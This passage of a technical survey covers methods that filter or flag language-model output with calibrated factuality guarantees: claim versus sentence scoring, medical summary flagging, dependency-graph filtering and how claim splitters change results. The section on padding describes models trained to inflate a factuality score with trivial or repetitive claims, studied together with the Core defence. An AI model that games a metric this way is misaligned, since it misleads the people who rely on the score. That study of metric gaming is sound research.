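The drawback is that the filter must keep or delete each sentence whole. In Marwick's biography, a perfect sentence filter would leave only "She studied in Vienna and described two species of alpine moss." That preserves two of the six true claims, and the reader no longer knows who "she" is. Deleting one sentence can also change the meaning of another. Suppose a biography says "In 1898 Marwick hired Ada Lorne. She later moved to Oslo", and only the year is wrong. The filter deletes the first sentence, and "she" then seems to mean Marwick rather than Lorne.

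### Are claims easier to score than sentences?

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues compared claims and sentences on the same responses in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). They asked five models for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They scored each response by drawing ten more from the same model and measuring how consistent those were with the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims and graded both claims and sentences against Wikipedia. A sentence contained about five claims on average.

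These are the results for biographies. The AUC columns give the best result from any scoring method:

| Model | Claims true | Sentences true | Best AUC for claims | Best AUC for sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 46.2% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 45.5% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.7% | 34.7% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.2% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.6% | 41.1% | 0.79 | 0.72 |

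On the science and geography question sets, the best AUC was 0.67 to 0.72 for claims and 0.57 to 0.67 for sentences. The AUC was higher for claims with every model on both sets, by 0.05 to 0.12.

The columns for true claims and true sentences show how much bundling matters. If Gemini 2.5 Flash made independent errors and every sentence had exactly five claims, only 0.723^5, or about 20%, of its sentences would be entirely true. The actual figure is 46%, which suggests that errors cluster in certain sentences, although differences in sentence length also play a part. Clustering limits the damage, but a perfect sentence filter would still delete about 36% of the true claims, because they share a sentence with a false one. (This calculation again assumes sentences of equal length. The two columns also aren't exactly comparable, since Bouchard and colleagues left out subjective claims but graded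 every sentence.)

The most reliable claim score was also one of the simplest. A small language-inference model estimates how strongly each extra response supports the claim, and the score is the average of those estimates. This method was the best, or within 0.01 of the best, for every model and question set. When it is applied to a sentence, it has to give a single number even if another response supports only part of the sentence, which probably explains some of the gap between claims and sentences. But scoring sentences takes less computation. With ten extra responses, 25 claims require 250 comparisons and a model call to extract the claims, while five sentences require 50 comparisons and no extraction.

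Sentences often worked better than claims for one scoring method, which turns the unit into a question, has the model answer it several times and checks whether the answers agree. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The obvious question is what her profession was, but "comedian" is also a correct answer, so disagreement doesn't indicate an error. A sentence that lists all her professions allows a question with one complete answer. Sentences had the higher AUC in seven of ten comparisons using this method, though the best claim scores from other methods beat both its sentence and claim versions.

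The study compared scores and didn't test guarantees, but the weaker scores for sentences would force a calibrated filter to delete more true text.

### Flagging sentences in medical summaries

Bundling matters less if a system only marks doubtful sentences for someone to check, because no true text is lost. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, take this approach to medical summaries. Their system flags summary sentences that the source may not support. It also highlights source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. It makes a separate promise about each type of error:

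- **Unsupported sentences:** P(a summary contains an unsupported sentence without a flag) ≤ α.
- **Omissions:** E[share of a document's omissions that the system fails to highlight] ≤ α, with at least 95% confidence over calibration sets.

An omission is a source sentence that is important and that the summary doesn't cover. A document without omissions counts as 0%.

Under the guarantee for unsupported sentences, a whole document fails if the system misses even one. The guarantee for omissions limits only the average share missed, so the system can still miss omissions in many documents. At a target of 15%, it failed to highlight at least one omission in 56–94% of long documents.

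For unsupported sentences, calibration uses the same rule as the abstention method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, with a loss of 1 for each document that has an unflagged error. Omissions are harder because they involve two scores, one for how important a source sentence is and one for how likely the summary is to have left it out. The system highlights a sentence only if both scores pass their thresholds. Both thresholds need calibration, because adding an uncalibrated test for absence can discard omissions that the calibrated importance threshold caught. When Bedi and colleagues added such a test, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%.

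They solve this by calibrating the two thresholds as a pair. They list 441 pairs in an order fixed in advance, from the most permissive to the strictest, and test them in that order until one fails. Among the pairs that passed, they choose the one that highlights the fewest sentences. The fixed order lets them test many pairs without holding each one to a stricter standard. At the 15% target, the method needs at least 19 calibration documents. With fewer, no pair can pass, and the system highlights the entire source.

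In the experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, GPT-5 labelled the errors and GPT-5-mini scored the sentences. The table shows averages at a 15% target:

| Source documents | Summaries with an unflagged error | Summary sentences flagged | Share of omissions missed | Source sentences highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 12.2% | 14% | 5.7% | 29% |
| Hospital notes | 12.5% | 14% | 10.4% | 62% |
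| Radiology findings | 5.7% | 24% | 2.0% | 26% |
| Notes for discharge summaries | 12.8% | 23% | 9.1% | 66% |
| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 8% | 7.4% | 72% |

The system met both targets in every case. To check for unsupported sentences, a reader has to look at only 8–24% of the summary, whereas two methods that could only accept or reject whole summaries rejected 28–84% of them to control the same risk. Checking for omissions takes much more work. For the three types of long document, the reader has to go through most of the source, which a summary is supposed to make unnecessary.

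The guarantee covers flags, and people still have to act on them. In a small trial, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE. With CARE, the share of omissions highlighted by either the clinician or the system rose from 50% to 79%, and reviews took no longer. The share highlighted by the clinicians themselves rose from 50% to 60%, but the increase was not statistically significant. They edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not the system had flagged them, so a flag may not lead to a correction.

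The guarantees also depend on GPT-5's labels. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians label 15 of the doctor–patient conversations. The system missed 7% of omissions on average by one clinician's labels, but 21% by the other's, which is above the target. These figures are imprecise because they come from so few conversations, but they show that clinicians can disagree about which omissions matter.

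### Keeping the important sentences

A summary can also consist entirely of sentences copied from the source. It then contains no invented statements, and the main danger is that it leaves out something important. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, promise that

P(the summary keeps at least a fraction β of the important sentences) ≥ 1−α.

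This guarantee is about recall, the share of important material that the summary includes, whereas a claim filter's guarantee is about precision, the share of the retained text that is correct. Copying the whole document would therefore satisfy the recall guarantee trivially, just as returning an empty response would satisfy the claim filter's. The recall guarantee also doesn't cover whether the source is true.

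Calibration gives each document the highest threshold that still keeps enough of its important sentences. For example, if a document has four important sentences with importance scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, its threshold is 0.3 if the summary must keep all four and 0.6 if 75% is enough. For α = 20% and 100 calibration documents, the system uses the 20th smallest of these thresholds and keeps every sentence that scores at least that high.

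These are the results with α = 20% and β = 80%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the sentences:

| Source | Sentences labelled important | Sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls | 10% | 63% |
| Customer-service conversations | 27% | 51% |
| News articles | 10% | 74% |
| Scientific papers (abstract, introduction and conclusion) | 6% | 59% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 81% | 86% |

A "summary" that keeps 63% of an earnings call is very long when only a tenth of the sentences matter.

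Asking a model for a complete summary produces shorter text than extracting sentences does, but with no guarantee. On the earnings calls, Kuwahara and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to write summaries that retained a given share of the important information. Only 55–70% of the summaries did so, while the conformal method's target was 80%. They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the extracted sentences, with instructions to preserve everything. The rewritten text was as short as a directly prompted summary and kept much more of the important information, though less than the extract. Rewriting loses the guarantee, for the same reason that merging claims can undermine a claim filter.

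Whoever labels the calibration set decides what counts as important. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that a doctor and an administrator may care about different details in the same clinical notes. Each can label their own calibration set and get a different threshold.

### When one claim depends on another

A claim filter can leave a step in a calculation without its support, as in the earlier problem about the slope of a line. A simpler problem used by Rubin-Toles and colleagues asks how much John paid for physical therapy. He went twice a week for six weeks, for two hours at a time, at $125 per hour. The model's solution has four steps:

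1. John went to therapy 6 × 2 = 12 times.
2. Each session cost 2 × 125 = $250.
3. So he paid 250 × 12 = $3,000.
4. The answer is 3,000.

An ordinary claim filter deleted step 2. Every remaining step is true, so the output is error-free, as promised, but the reader can't see where the 250 came from. Scoring sentences instead of claims wouldn't help, because each step is already a sentence.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, coherent factuality. An ordered list of claims y₁, …, yₘ meets it if

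each yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question and accepted background knowledge.

Everything deducible from true premises is true, so a coherently factual output contains no false claims. An output with no false claims can still fail to be coherently factual, as the therapy example shows. Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined, because a step that is immediate for a mathematician may need explaining to a schoolchild. What counts as background knowledge also depends on the question. A solution can usually assume that √2 is irrational, but not if the task is to prove it.

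### Filtering with a graph

Applying this standard requires a graph of which claims rely on which others. GPT-4o draws this graph from the question and the list of claims, with an arrow from each claim to every claim that relies on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims that it relies on, directly or through other claims. A filtered solution may contain a claim only if it also contains all of that claim's ancestors.

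Filtering and calibration then work as follows:

1. Score each claim, for example by how often it appears in five other responses.
2. For each possible threshold, delete the claims that score too low, and then delete every claim that has lost an ancestor. A solution with m claims has at most m+1 filtered versions, from the empty one to the full text.
3. For each calibration response, have judges check these versions, starting with the strictest threshold, and record where the first one fails the standard.
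4. Use these numbers to choose a threshold, as in ordinary claim filtering. For a new solution, output the longest version that the threshold allows.

In the therapy problem, step 3 relies on steps 1 and 2, and step 4 relies on step 3. With invented confidence scores, the method might produce this:

| Step | Ancestors | Own score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of sessions | None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
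| 2. Cost per session | None | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3. Total cost | 1, 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4. Answer | 1, 2, 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.6, an ordinary filter keeps steps 1, 3 and 4. The graph-based filter uses the same scores but keeps only step 1, because steps 3 and 4 rely on step 2, which falls below the threshold. The weighted score reduces such losses by averaging a claim's own score with the median score of the claims that rely on it. The rationale is that a step is probably right if the model is confident about what follows from it. Step 2 then scores 0.68, and the filter keeps all four steps.

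One shortcut is to run the ordinary filter first and then remove any claims that have lost their support. The output is coherent if the graph is right, but the extra deletions come after calibration, so the procedure removes more claims than the target requires.

### Results on mathematics problems

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments. The graph-based method met its targets for coherent factuality, the stricter standard, while independent claim filtering fell short. The graph-based method kept close to 80% of claims when 90% of the solutions were coherently factual, and nearly 90% of claims when 85% were. Independent filtering had deleted about a tenth of the claims to reach 90% by its own, weaker standard, so requiring coherence seems to mean deleting roughly another tenth of the claims.

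Keeping the support for each step doesn't guarantee that the solution reaches an answer. With the graph-based method at a 90% target, 64% of error-free solutions contained the correct final answer, the same share as with independent filtering. In one problem, independent filtering kept the correct answer, 11/2, but removed the inequality it follows from, while the graph-based method kept the inequality and removed the answer. A student might prefer the version with the inequality, while someone who only needs the number would prefer the one with the answer.

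Coherent solutions were easier for another model to check. Rubin-Toles and colleagues took cases where coherent and independent filtering gave different outputs and asked GPT-4o whether each output contained an error. It misjudged 19% of the coherent outputs and 37% of the independently filtered ones, mostly by reporting errors that weren't there. A missing step can look like a mistake. They didn't test this with human readers.

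They also asked the model to complete the filtered solutions. Its original solutions had an error rate of 28%. After filtering at a 95% target, the error rate of the completed solutions was 10% when the model started from a coherent output and 26% when it started from an independently filtered one. At a 90% target, the rates were 11% and 17%. A coherent partial solution is evidently a better starting point, although the guarantee does not cover the completions.

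### Correcting each step as the model writes

If the second step of a solution is wrong, a filter can only delete that step and everything that relies on it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) presents a method for scientific problems that tries to fix the error instead. The method checks a solution one sentence at a time, using rules that look for violations of physical laws, a language model's assessment, and a comparison of the text with any equations or images. If a sentence fails, the method discards it and everything after it, and the model continues from the sentences that passed. On average, each problem took about two attempts and 16 checks.

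The method solved 50.1% of the problems in PhyX, a set of physics questions with images, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4 and 49.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Its score for scientific validity was 91.7%, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4 and 82.1% for DeepSeek-R1. On MATH, it solved 48.9% of the problems, compared with 71.2% for DeepSeek-R1, though its validity score was again higher.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the method. Mo and colleagues say they built the system on ByteDance's Doubao model, but their listed results for the system without their additions are identical to GPT-4's. It is also unclear whether the graph helps. On PhyX, a version with sentence checks and regeneration but no graph had higher accuracy (53.1%) and validity (92.1%) than the full system.

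Mo and colleagues state as a theorem that everything before the first rejected sentence is valid, but this assumes that the checks never approve a false sentence. Such mistakes matter more when the system keeps trying until something passes, because a false statement that the checks can't detect will be accepted. A conformal guarantee can allow for this if the calibration examples have gone through the same checking and regeneration, since a threshold calibrated on first drafts would not be valid for the corrected text.

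### What if the graph is wrong?

The obvious objection to these methods is that the language model that draws the graph may get the dependencies wrong. For the method of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, the effect of such errors depends on what the judges check during calibration.

If annotators read each filtered version and judge whether it is coherent, the guarantee holds even if the graph is useless, because the proof requires only exchangeability. A bad graph produces more incoherent versions, so calibration sets a stricter threshold and the filter deletes more, as it would with a bad score.

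Reading every version takes a lot of work, and in the worst case the number of combinations to judge grows exponentially with the number of claims. A quicker method is to judge each claim once, by asking whether it would be true if its ancestors were true, and to rely on the graph for which claims depend on which. Errors in the graph can then affect the guarantee. If the graph for the therapy problem lacked the arrow from step 2 to step 3, the filter could delete the cost per session and keep the total, and the result would still count as coherent under the quicker method.

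On the MATH problems, thresholds calibrated with the cheaper labels still met their targets when people judged the complete outputs. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also inspected ten of GPT-4o's graphs and found all ten valid by their definition. But that result is compatible with a true validity rate as low as 74% (at 95% confidence), and GPT-4o had difficulty with longer solutions. Only four of ten graphs by Llama 3.1 70B were valid.

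Llama's graphs also sometimes contained cycles, in which claims rely on each other. In those cases, the researchers replaced the graph with a chain in which each step relies on all the earlier ones. A chain preserves the support for every step the filter keeps, but removing one doubtful step also removes everything after it. When the researchers used chains for all the MATH problems, the filter kept fewer claims at most targets.

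A less accurate graph can be more useful. In a comparison on ten problems, the filter kept more claims with GPT-4o's graphs than with graphs people drew by hand. The handmade graphs recorded only what follows from true premises, while GPT-4o also drew arrows between false claims. With these extra arrows, when the filter deletes a mistake, it also deletes the claims based on it.

The approach also requires text in which some claims follow from others. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on the *FActScore* biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, because the facts of a person's life don't form a chain of deductions.

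## How does the way a response is split change what is certified?

Every claim filter depends on a splitter to divide responses into claims, but researchers have no agreed rule for where one claim ends and the next begins. Rubin-Toles and colleagues assume that a splitter is available and do not define a claim's boundaries. The choice of splitter hardly matters for some guarantees, but for others it can determine whether a system meets its target.

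### What a faithful split leaves unchanged

A split is faithful if the claims together have exactly the same content as the original text. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which deals with checking the work of AI agents, states the condition formally. A statement G must be equivalent to all of its parts taken together,

G ≡ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₘ,

where ∧ means "and". Each part must be necessary, and the parts together must be sufficient. If a splitter follows this rule each time it cuts a claim, the original statement is still equivalent to all the smallest claims taken together.

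A response is error-free exactly when all of its claims are true, however finely the splitter divides it. For example, "Marwick was a Scottish botanist" is true if and only if "Marwick was Scottish" and "Marwick was a botanist" are both true. So with a judge that makes no mistakes, every faithful splitter gives the same share of error-free responses before filtering.

A splitter could return the whole response as a single claim. The filter would then either show the full text or abstain by withholding it, and the error-free guarantee would still hold.

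### What a finer split changes

Any promise about the share of true claims depends on how the splitter counts. Suppose a response has ten claims, nine of them true. Here are three ways to cut one of those claims into four:

| Split | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| One true claim becomes four true claims | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| The false claim becomes three true claims and one false one | 13 | 12 | 92% |
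| The false claim becomes four false claims | 13 | 9 | 69% |

The third row could come from "Marwick was born in Perth on 4 March 1871", where the place, month and year are right and the day is wrong. The last row could come from a splitter that repeats an error with different amounts of detail: Marwick won a medal, she won the Carrow Medal, she won a medal in 1912, and she won the Carrow Medal in 1912. The text is the same in all four rows, but in the last one it fails a requirement that 90% of claims be true and exceeds a limit of three false claims per response, like the one Cherian and colleagues used.

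The split also affects how much text the filter keeps. If the splitter treats Marwick's place and date of birth as one claim, the filter has to delete both to remove the wrong day. If the splitter separates them, the filter can keep the birthplace. If it also separates the day, month and year, the filter could keep "March 1871" as well.

However, a finer split can also make the filter stricter. A response's safe threshold depends on its highest-scoring false claim, so each additional false claim can raise it. Suppose "Marwick won the Carrow Medal in 1912" scores 0.70, and a finer splitter adds "Marwick won a medal", which is also false but scores 0.82 because it is vaguer. The response's safe threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.82. If enough calibration responses change in this way, the threshold applied to all responses rises too. At 0.82, the filter would delete the true claims about Perth (0.81)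 and Vienna (0.78).

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose each response has k false claims whose scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. To remove all the errors from 90% of responses, the threshold below which claims are removed must be 0.9^(1/k), which is 0.90 for one false claim, 0.95 for two and 0.97 for four. Finer splitting therefore does harm when it repeats one error across several claims, though the real effect should be smaller than in this model because those claims probably have similar scores. Finer splitting helps when it separates true details from false ones.

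### How much do splitters differ?

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied several splitters to the same 6,000 biographies, which 12 language models had written about 500 people. They then calculated the *FActScore* factuality score, which is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, with a penalty for short responses. The table also shows how many of the claims their source sentence supports, according to a language model:

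| Splitter | Claims per biography | Supported by the source sentence | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| *FActScore* prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt to split "as much as possible" | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

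The number of claims varies more than twofold across the prompted splitters, but the score varies by only about two points. The parser produces about as many claims as the fourth splitter, yet its score is 11 points lower, probably because its claims are worse. For example, it produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees. Its errors also changed the ranking of models. GPT-4's biographies scored higher than ChatGPT's with every prompted splitter but lower with the parser.

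The examples in a prompt seem to matter more than the instructions. The *FActScore* prompt and the prompt to split as much as possible used the same examples and produced identical claims for the sentence about Nash. Wanner and colleagues got more claims by writing new examples, in which each claim describes a property of one thing or a relation between two. Still, none of the splitters separated the day, month and year in a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death.

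Differences between splitters can be larger on other kinds of text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compares four splitters, each using GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The number of claims ranged from 7,420 to 27,717, depending on the splitter. VeriScore produced the fewest, partly because it extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable.

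Metropolitansky and Larson argue that splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but one could go on to extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They therefore don't judge a split by how fine it is.

Even with a written definition of a claim, people and models can split the same answer differently. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) defines a claim as a minimal fact that is indivisible, complete, verifiable and understandable without its context. People used this definition to split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's claims matched the human ones with an F1 of only 36%, even when near-identical wording counted as a match. F1 combines the share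 of the model's claims that match with the share of human claims that it finds. A small model trained on the human splits reached 64%. Newer models would probably do better.

### Padding a response with trivial claims

If a guarantee depends on the share of true claims, a system can meet it by adding claims that are almost certainly true. Marwick's biography has six true claims out of eight, or 75%. Adding twelve statements such as "Marwick was a person" would raise that to 18 out of 20, or 90%, without correcting either false claim.

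Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how well this works. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write either uninformative or repetitive biographies. They also developed Core, a method that selects claims before anyone checks them. These are the resulting factuality scores:

| Biographies | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
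| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Core selects the most informative set of claims in which no claim follows from another. A claim's weight is −log P(claim | trivial facts), where the trivial facts are statements such as "this person exists". A claim with a 99% probability given those facts has a weight of 0.01, while one with a 1% probability has a weight of 4.6. Core keeps a combined claim when it carries more information than its parts do together. For example, if a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, it would score 50% when split into two claims, but Core keeps the combined claim, so the score is 0%.

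Padding a response with trivial claims doesn't help a system meet the error-free promise, because the false claims are still there. But it can make the filter look less destructive than it is. If the filter keeps five of Marwick's eight claims, retention is 63%. If the response also includes twelve trivial claims and the filter keeps them all, retention rises to 17 out of 20, or 85%.

A designer could use Core to define the share of true claims or to measure retention. But the filter must still check every claim that can appear in the output, including those Core leaves out, for the error-free promise to hold.

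### Finer splits and the judge's mistakes

Two faithful splits of a response are logically equivalent, but a judge may not treat them alike. When claims are coarse, the judge may accept a claim with several parts even though the evidence supports only some of them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly made this error in its error analysis. If this happens during calibration, the threshold may be too low.

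Splitting a response into finer claims gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it rejects each true claim with a 2% probability, independently of the others, it will find at least one "error" in 33% of error-free responses with 20 claims and in 55% of those with 40. The guarantee still holds, because these mistakes can only make the threshold stricter, but the filter deletes more text.

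Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, measured the overall effect on fact-checking. They asked GPT-4o mini to check ChatGPT's answers to questions of general knowledge, either whole or claim by claim, and combined the claim scores into one verdict per answer. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported answers:

| Splitter | Claims per answer | Accuracy |
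|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65.3% |
| VeriScore | 5.05 | 67.3% |
| WiCE | 5.41 | 64.4% |
| *FActScore* | 8.69 | 57.9% |

A moderate split helped slightly, and the finest one clearly did harm. Weaker checkers tended to benefit more from splitting. On claims from Wikipedia, the finest split raised the accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. Revising a poor split can help. When a model looked for errors in the *FActScore* splits and revised the claims based on those errors, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. On a set of political claims, the same procedure raised accuracy by only half a point.

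Other studies also find that the smallest claims aren't always the easiest to check. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some checkers do best with claims larger than those the usual splitters produce. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved performance only if each claim came with its own matching evidence, and could make it worse when the checker received the same evidence for every claim.

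These studies measured fact-checking accuracy and did not calibrate filters with different splitters. Their results still matter for a guarantee because calibration relies on the judge's labels, and a poor split can make those labels less accurate.

### When a claim loses its context

Cutting a claim out of its sentence can change whether it is true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." A splitter might shorten this to "France has a population of 64.5 million". A reference that includes the overseas departments would contradict the short version but not the original.

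Splitting a response can also lead a judge to approve a claim using evidence about the wrong person. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that includes a sentence about a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the extracted claim only replaces "she" with "Ann Jansson", a judge could approve it using evidence about someone else with the same name.

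How much context a claim needs can be hard to tell in advance. Metropolitansky and Larson use the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might reject this seemingly complete claim after finding that Smith opposes regulation of AI. In contrast, the claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount needs no more context, even though it seems incomplete, because "the court" can only mean the US Supreme Court.

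They therefore test whether more context would change the verdict:

1. For a claim C, write a version C_max that includes as much of the missing context as possible. For John Smith, C_max would mention the podcast and its topic.
2. Search for evidence on C and C_max separately.
3. Check whether the evidence supports each version, and whether the evidence for C also supports C_max.

Claimify, the splitter that Metropolitansky and Larson developed, did best. About 81% of its claims passed the test, compared with 78–79% for the other three splitters. Across the four splitters and two search engines, the verdicts differed for 11.5–13.5% of claims. Some of these differences may come from the separate searches rather than the missing context.

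For a factuality guarantee, the most worrying cases are the 6.5–8.2% of claims that were supported on their own but not when their context was included. A judge who sees only the short claim would label it true, and calibration would treat it as safe. In another 7–10% of cases, both versions were supported, but the evidence for the short claim didn't support the full one. For example, the claim that Miller "has been described as an architect" might come from a sentence about the architect of an immigration policy. A page about a building architect named Miller would support the short claim but not the full one.

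Adding context has a cost of its own. If every claim about Marwick began with "Edda Marwick, the botanist born on 4 March 1871", the wrong birthday would make all of them false. Gunjal and Durrett propose two criteria for the right amount:

- **Decontextuality:** the claim, read by itself, has the meaning it had in the response. It identifies the right people, places and events.
- **Minimality:** among the versions that meet the first criterion, choose the one that the largest number of documents would fully support.

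A molecular fact is a claim that meets both criteria. "Rugby player" is a better way to identify a particular Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents about him will mention that he plays rugby.

To measure how often added context causes problems, researchers wrote evidence that supported a claim's main point but not some other fact from the response. With a simple prompt for adding context, 13.4% of claims lost their support, and people who inspected those claims found unnecessary information in 72.5% of them. With a more restrictive prompt, 3.9% lost their support, and 43.8% of those contained unnecessary information. The share of all claims that both lost support and contained unnecessary information was therefore about 9.7% with the simple prompt and 1.7% with the restrictive one, an average of roughly 6%. If each claim independently has a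 6% chance of being affected, a response with 15 claims has about a 60% chance of containing at least one affected claim.

Liu and colleagues try to keep the context without letting one wrong detail make the whole claim count as wrong. Their system, TriQua, stores a simple statement, such as France's population, with separate qualifiers for the date and the exclusion. The judge receives them together but can mark one qualifier as wrong. On 157 biographies, the resulting factuality scores differed from human scores by an average of 7.9–8.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The difference was 9.2–10.1 points when a statement and its qualifiers counted as a single claim.

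The number of claims varies considerably with the splitter. From the same 200 long GPT-4 answers, a splitter that allows only simple statements extracted 5,198 claims and VeriScore extracted 10,686. TriQua extracted 10,032 claims, or 15,216 units if each qualifier counts separately.

A filter can't always delete a wrong qualifier and keep the rest. Removing the year from "Marwick won a medal in 1912" leaves a weaker claim, which is at least as likely to be true. But if the filter removes "excluding overseas departments" from a claim about France, it leaves a different claim, which may be false even if the original was true.

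### What if the splitter makes mistakes?

A splitter can miss something in the response, invent a claim or distort one. None of these mistakes affects the formal guarantee on the retained claims, because Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem covers the whole filter, including the splitter, and doesn't require the splitter to be faithful. But the guarantee is about the claims on the splitter's list. Whether it extends to the text the user reads depends on how the system produces that text. The system can write new text from the retained claims alone, or it can delete parts of the original and leave the rest unchanged.

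The table assumes that the deletions are accurate and that a merger, if there is one, adds no errors:

| Splitter's mistake | New text from the retained claims | Original text with parts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a statement | The text omits it, so the guarantee covers the text | It remains unchecked, so the guarantee doesn't cover the text |
| Invents a claim | The text may include it, and the guarantee covers it | The text doesn't include it, but it may make the filter stricter |
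| Turns a false statement into a true claim | The text has the true version, and the guarantee covers it | The false version may remain, so the guarantee doesn't cover the text |
| Turns a true statement into a false claim | The filter treats it as an error, and the guarantee covers the text | The filter may delete true text, but the guarantee covers the rest |
| Makes a claim ambiguous | The guarantee covers only the judge's reading | The guarantee covers only the judge's reading |

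**Missed statements** are common with some splitters. Metropolitansky and Larson broke sentences into individual details and checked which ones the extracted claims included. VeriScore's claims covered 56% of the verifiable details, compared with 88% for Claimify and 92% for the most complete splitter. Claimify deliberately extracts nothing from a sentence if it has several possible meanings and the context doesn't settle which one is right.

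When a system writes new text from the claims that pass the filter, it loses any details missing from the claim list, and the usual retention figures don't count that loss. If the list covers 56% of the details, a filter that keeps 90% of the listed claims may preserve only about half of the details. When a system edits the original text instead, the result is worse, because the other 44% can reach the user without a score.

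A splitter can also miss the relation between two statements. Suppose a biography says "Marwick left Vienna because the university expelled her", and the splitter returns two claims, that she left Vienna and that the university expelled her. The split is unfaithful because it omits the claim that she left because of the expulsion. If she left because of illness, both claims could be true, and so could new text that lists them separately, but the original sentence would be false.

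**Invented claims**, counted here as all claims that don't follow from the source and its context, accounted for 0.8–10.9% of the output of the four splitters that Metropolitansky and Larson compared. The judge checks these claims against the reference like any others, so the filter can control the false ones. A true claim that the splitter invented may still reach the user, even though the original response didn't contain it.

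If the splitter changes a fact when it extracts a claim, it can hide an error in the original response. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) describes a response that gives a false date of birth for Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter replaces it with the true date, 18 December 1949, the judge approves the claim. New text written from the approved claims would contain the correct date. But if the system keeps the original sentence because its claim passed, the user reads the wrong date in a text that is supposed to be guaranteed.

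Ambiguous claims are a problem for both kinds of output. Suppose that a judge approves "Ann Jansson is a Swedish footballer" and, using evidence about a different woman, "Ann Jansson won a medal in 1986". Each claim is true of someone, so the guarantee on claims holds as the judge reads them. A merger could then write "Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal in 1986", which is false. (Claims can also be true of the same person and still mislead in combination, which is a separate problem.)

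Two checks can catch many of these mistakes. The first tests whether the source sentence supports each claim. Wanner and colleagues recommend dropping any claim that fails, which removes invented claims and many distorted ones. The second tests whether the claims together support the source sentence. Huang calls this completeness and trained a small model to estimate it. A split that passes both checks is faithful, because the claims and the sentence then follow from each other.

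If a split fails, the system could treat the whole sentence as one claim. That claim is always faithful to the sentence, but the filter may remove more text. The checks usually rely on language models and can be wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson disagreed with their automatic check of the first kind on five of 80 sampled claims.

Huang also used the two checks and a measure of repetition as rewards to train a splitter with 780 million parameters. The source supported 98.96% of the claims it produced, compared with 94.77% for Qwen3-32B, a much larger model. But the same small model reached 98.94% without these rewards, and its completeness was 93.70% either way, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training on examples of good splits.

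### Why calibration and use need the same splitter

The guarantee holds even with a bad splitter, as long as the splitter doesn't change after calibration. The threshold depends on the scores of the false claims in the calibration set, and a different splitter would produce different false claims. The calibration responses and the new response would then no longer be exchangeable.

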